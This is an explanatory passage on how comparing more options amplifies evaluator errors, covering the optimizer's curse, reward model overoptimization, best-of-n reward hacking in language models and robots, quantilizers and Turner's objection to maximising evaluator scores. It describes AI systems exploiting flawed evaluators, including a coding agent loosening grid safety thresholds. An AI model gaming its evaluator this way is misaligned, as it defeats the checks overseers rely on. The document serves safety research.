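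## Does comparing more options make bad choices more likely?

A replay also has to let the system compare as many options as it will in use. A system that picks the best-scoring of 1,000 plans can behave differently from one that picks from 10, even if both use the same model and evaluation function. A wider search finds more good plans, but it also finds more plans whose scores are too high. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how the evaluation function errs on the options it scores highest.

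### Why the winner's score is too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because the highest estimate tends to be one with a positive error. The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. This finding still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of the paper's figures in 2007.

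The curse grows with the number of options. Suppose each of n options has a true value and an error, both drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option's score is their sum, so scores have a standard deviation of √2. If m(n) is the average highest of n standard normal draws, the top score averages √2 × m(n). True value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the top score, which is m(n)/√2.

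| Options | Average top score | Winner's true value | Winner's overestimate | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Anyone who believes the top score will be more disappointed when choosing from 1,000 options than from 10. But the option chosen from 1,000 is more than twice as good as the one chosen from 10, so searching less would be a mistake.

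Smith and Winkler recommend correcting each estimate with Bayesian methods, which combine it with what is known about such options in general. Here that means halving every score, which doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking can change if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have a variance of 1, plan A scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and plan B scores 2 with an error variance of 1. The corrected scores are 3 × 1/(1 + 3) = 0.75 for A and 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1 for B, so B is the better choice.

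### When errors grow faster than values

A very high score can come from a very good option, a very large error or a combination of the two. If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that a combination is the most likely explanation. If the error distribution has heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are much less rare, a very high score probably comes from a single huge error and is weak evidence of the option's true value.

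As an extreme example, suppose a scoring program is exact except that one option in 1,000 triggers a fault and scores 10 regardless of its true value. With 10 options, the true value of the highest-scoring option averages 1.52, and with 100 it averages 2.27. With 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the fault, and the average falls to 1.19. With 10,000, the average is almost zero, about the same as choosing at random.

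*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the values, an option's expected true value returns to the average as its score increases. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

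Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) studied the case where true value has an upper limit in *Whether or Where?*. If the errors in estimating value are normally distributed, the chosen option's true value approaches that limit as more options are compared. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails, the chosen option's true value levels off above the average for all options. If the errors are heavy-tailed, it falls back to that average.

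Selection can do even worse than chance with normally distributed errors if the evaluator makes larger errors on bad options. Suppose familiar plans are worth 1 and the evaluator's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5, while unfamiliar plans are worth −1 and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. With one plan of each kind, the familiar one scores higher 83% of the time. With 500 of each, the highest score averages about 2.5 among the familiar plans and about 5.1 among the unfamiliar ones. The search then nearly always picks an unfamiliar plan, while choosing at random would do so only half the time.

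### The first systematic measurement with language models

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train a language model or to select among its answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when this selects too strongly for high scores. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy score and checked the gold scores of those answers.

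One method was best-of-n, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how strongly this selects, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the returned answers and ordinary samples. An answer that outscores a fraction u of ordinary samples is n × u^(n−1) times as likely to be returned as to be sampled. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the returned answers gives

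KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so doubling a large n adds only about 0.7.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

which peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also trained models by reinforcement learning against the proxy, and the gold score again rose and fell, though along a slightly different curve.

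If the errors were normal and independent of quality, the gold score would never have fallen, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which could hold in its training data but not for extremely long answers. Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

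### What has changed since 2022

Theory now explains why best-of-n can get worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how far the chosen answer falls short of a good one. The limit is roughly

C/n + ε√n,

where C is larger if the model rarely writes good answers and ε is the evaluator's typical error. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, this gives 1.03 for n = 10, 0.20 for n = 100 and 1.00 for n = 10,000. They also proved that on some problems the shortfall really does grow with √n.

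*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain from selection grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. That formula fitted much better than √M, though often only slightly better than log M. In the simplest version of the paper's theory, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The paper recommends increasing selection pressure, measured by KL, in line with log M.

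Real failures may be less common than the 2022 curves suggest. Gui and colleagues examined sets of 32 answers to questions in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. The highest-scoring answers were rarely worse than average, and only in programming. But we can't tell from sets of 32 what would happen with thousands.

They also explain why ordinary tests of a reward model can miss the problem. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the chosen answers come from the top 1% by score. A reward model can rank answers well overall but be unreliable in that top 1%. In one of their simulations, selection made the results worse even though the scorer ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

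Errors matter more when a choice can hurt someone. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking …* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robot arms that had to move objects safely, for example without touching nearby hands. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a simulator scored each one for progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator.

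| Simulator used for scoring | Candidates | Task completed safely | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Without errors | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection helped even with the faulty simulator, but it prevented far fewer violations than it did with the accurate one. In some tasks, comparing more candidates made results worse. In one group of tasks involving people, going from 30 candidates to 75 cut safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers highlighted such groups because they showed the problem, and this one had only 50 trials per setting.

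Khattar and colleagues tried rejecting every action that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, but this filter did not solve the problem. In the same set of situations, the number of unsafe actions that passed the filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A wider search finds more unsafe actions that the simulator predicts to be safe, and no filter based on the same predictions can remove them.

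### Limiting the selection, and what that costs

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. The actions are drawn from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's guarantee that picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% at most 100 times.

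The guarantee holds because picking at random from the top 1% of a person's plans makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the person chose. If one in 100,000 of the person's plans would be disastrous, the quantilizer picks a disastrous one at most once in 1,000 decisions on average, even if the evaluator gives these plans its highest scores. With the same evaluator, a search that took the best of a million of the person's plans would almost certainly pick a disastrous one.

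Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can only choose a plan that is among the n samples, so the probability of choosing any given plan is at most n times the probability of getting it in a single sample.

A quantilizer gives up the best plans, and its small risks add up over many decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 decisions is 63%. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and that much depends on the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would choose the acceptable level of risk. It adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make any agent it builds a quantilizer too. MIRI answers that building an unrestricted maximiser could be a bizarre action under the base distribution, so the quantilizer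 would be unlikely to do it.

Another option is to stop before the true value falls. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a theoretical case for this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer has supplied an impractical amount of information about what people want. Random behaviour is safe but useless, and limited optimisation can be better than both random behaviour and unrestricted optimisation. One of their examples is a coding agent that reduces outages on a power grid by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns. Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others. They argue that the problem would remain under a more realistic assumption, but prove this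 only for a simplified case.

It is hard to know when to stop early because, as Huang and colleagues note, the best number of samples can differ between prompts and may be impossible to know in advance. Gui and colleagues set a limit using answers already marked right or wrong, and the limit helped on separate data, but many tasks have no marked answers.

Developers often limit the KL divergence from the original model during training, but this only limits the average change. Suppose training raises the chance of a disastrous answer from one in a billion to one in 1,000 and changes nothing else. The KL divergence would be only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and without becoming more useful. The two reward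 models they tested seemed to have light tails, but they think the errors in practice are probably not independent of quality.

Selection can also account for uncertainty. Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, sets a threshold and picks an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds that threshold. This limits how often the system picks a rare answer, for which the evaluator's errors may be large. The researchers proved that, for a given setting of the method, performance never drops below a certain level, no matter how many answers it samples. But the best setting depends on the evaluator's error, which developers may not know.

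*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) objects that methods which favour familiar answers can reject better ones that are only slightly unusual. Its method penalises answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model, and in its tests performance kept improving as the number of answers compared (n) grew. Soft best-of-n, a simpler method described in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), usually picks a high-scoring answer from a pool of samples, but not always the highest-scoring one. In the robot experiments, soft best-of-n raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% for one type of simulator error, but the best setting differed between error types.

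### Turner's objection to maximising an evaluator's score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that developers should not build agents that seek whatever their evaluator rates highest. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They train one part of it, the planner, to propose plans and another, the evaluator, to predict how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the planner seeks only high ratings, a plan that makes the evaluator wrongly predict a trillion diamonds would score better than one that would actually produce a million. A more capable planner can find more of the evaluator's flaws, so the evaluator would have to be reliable on every plan the planner could propose.

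Turner accepts planning. An agent that cares about diamonds could use that concern to guide its search, and would have no reason to look for plans that fool its own judgement. If it learned that certain plans confuse its evaluator, it would avoid them because they don't lead to diamonds. Its values would guide the search without being what the search tries to maximise, so they wouldn't have to withstand every possible trick.

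Critics reply that any strong planner still has to evaluate plans, because when it can't copy existing behaviour or learn by trial and error, it must predict the results of its options and judge them. Considering only two or three plans doesn't avoid this, because the process that produced them may already have selected strongly. If training gives the agent slightly wrong values, a capable agent will pursue the wrong outcome without needing to fool anyone.

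Turner is right that a system which searches for its evaluator's mistakes is more dangerous than one which occasionally benefits from them. If the delivery robot's goal is a low danger reading, it has a reason to drive where its sensor can't detect children, whereas if its goal is to keep the children safe, it has a reason to discount its sensor's readings in fog. But the optimizer's curse doesn't require an intention to exploit errors. The second robot still has to compare routes using imperfect estimates, and the more routes it compares, the more likely it is to choose one whose danger it has underestimated. Turner's proposal could remove the deliberate search for errors but not this accidental selection. It also depends on training an agent to have the right values, which nobody can yet do reliably.

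### When a wider search is harder to predict

If the scores are accurate and include everything people care about, a wider search only improves the choice. It can also make behavior more predictable. A robot that compares three random routes may choose differently each day, while one that compares every route by its exact length always takes the shortest. Even in chess, where an observer can't tell which move is best, a wider search makes the program more likely to win.

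A wider search makes a system's behavior less predictable when it includes options that the evaluator scores inaccurately. The system may then choose kinds of plans that were never chosen in smaller tests, and the results may get worse even as the scores rise. This matters more for systems that run many attempts and keep the highest-scoring one than for a model that weighs a few moves in its written reasoning.

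The limit on best-of-n can still help with prediction. If a model proposes a certain harmful plan in one of every 100,000 samples, a system that picks from 100 samples will choose that plan in at most one of every 1,000 decisions, however bad the evaluator is. Many search programs also improve their best candidates and score them again. The limit doesn't hold for these programs, because the later candidates don't come from the distribution that testers measured.

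Testing the whole system with a small search can't replace testing it with a full-size one. Suppose the evaluator is reliable except on one plan in 10,000, which it rates far too highly. A search over 100 plans would include such a plan in about 1% of decisions, and a search over 10,000 would include one in about 63%. Developers who tested only searches of up to 100 plans would probably see steady improvement and little sign of the failures that a larger search would cause.
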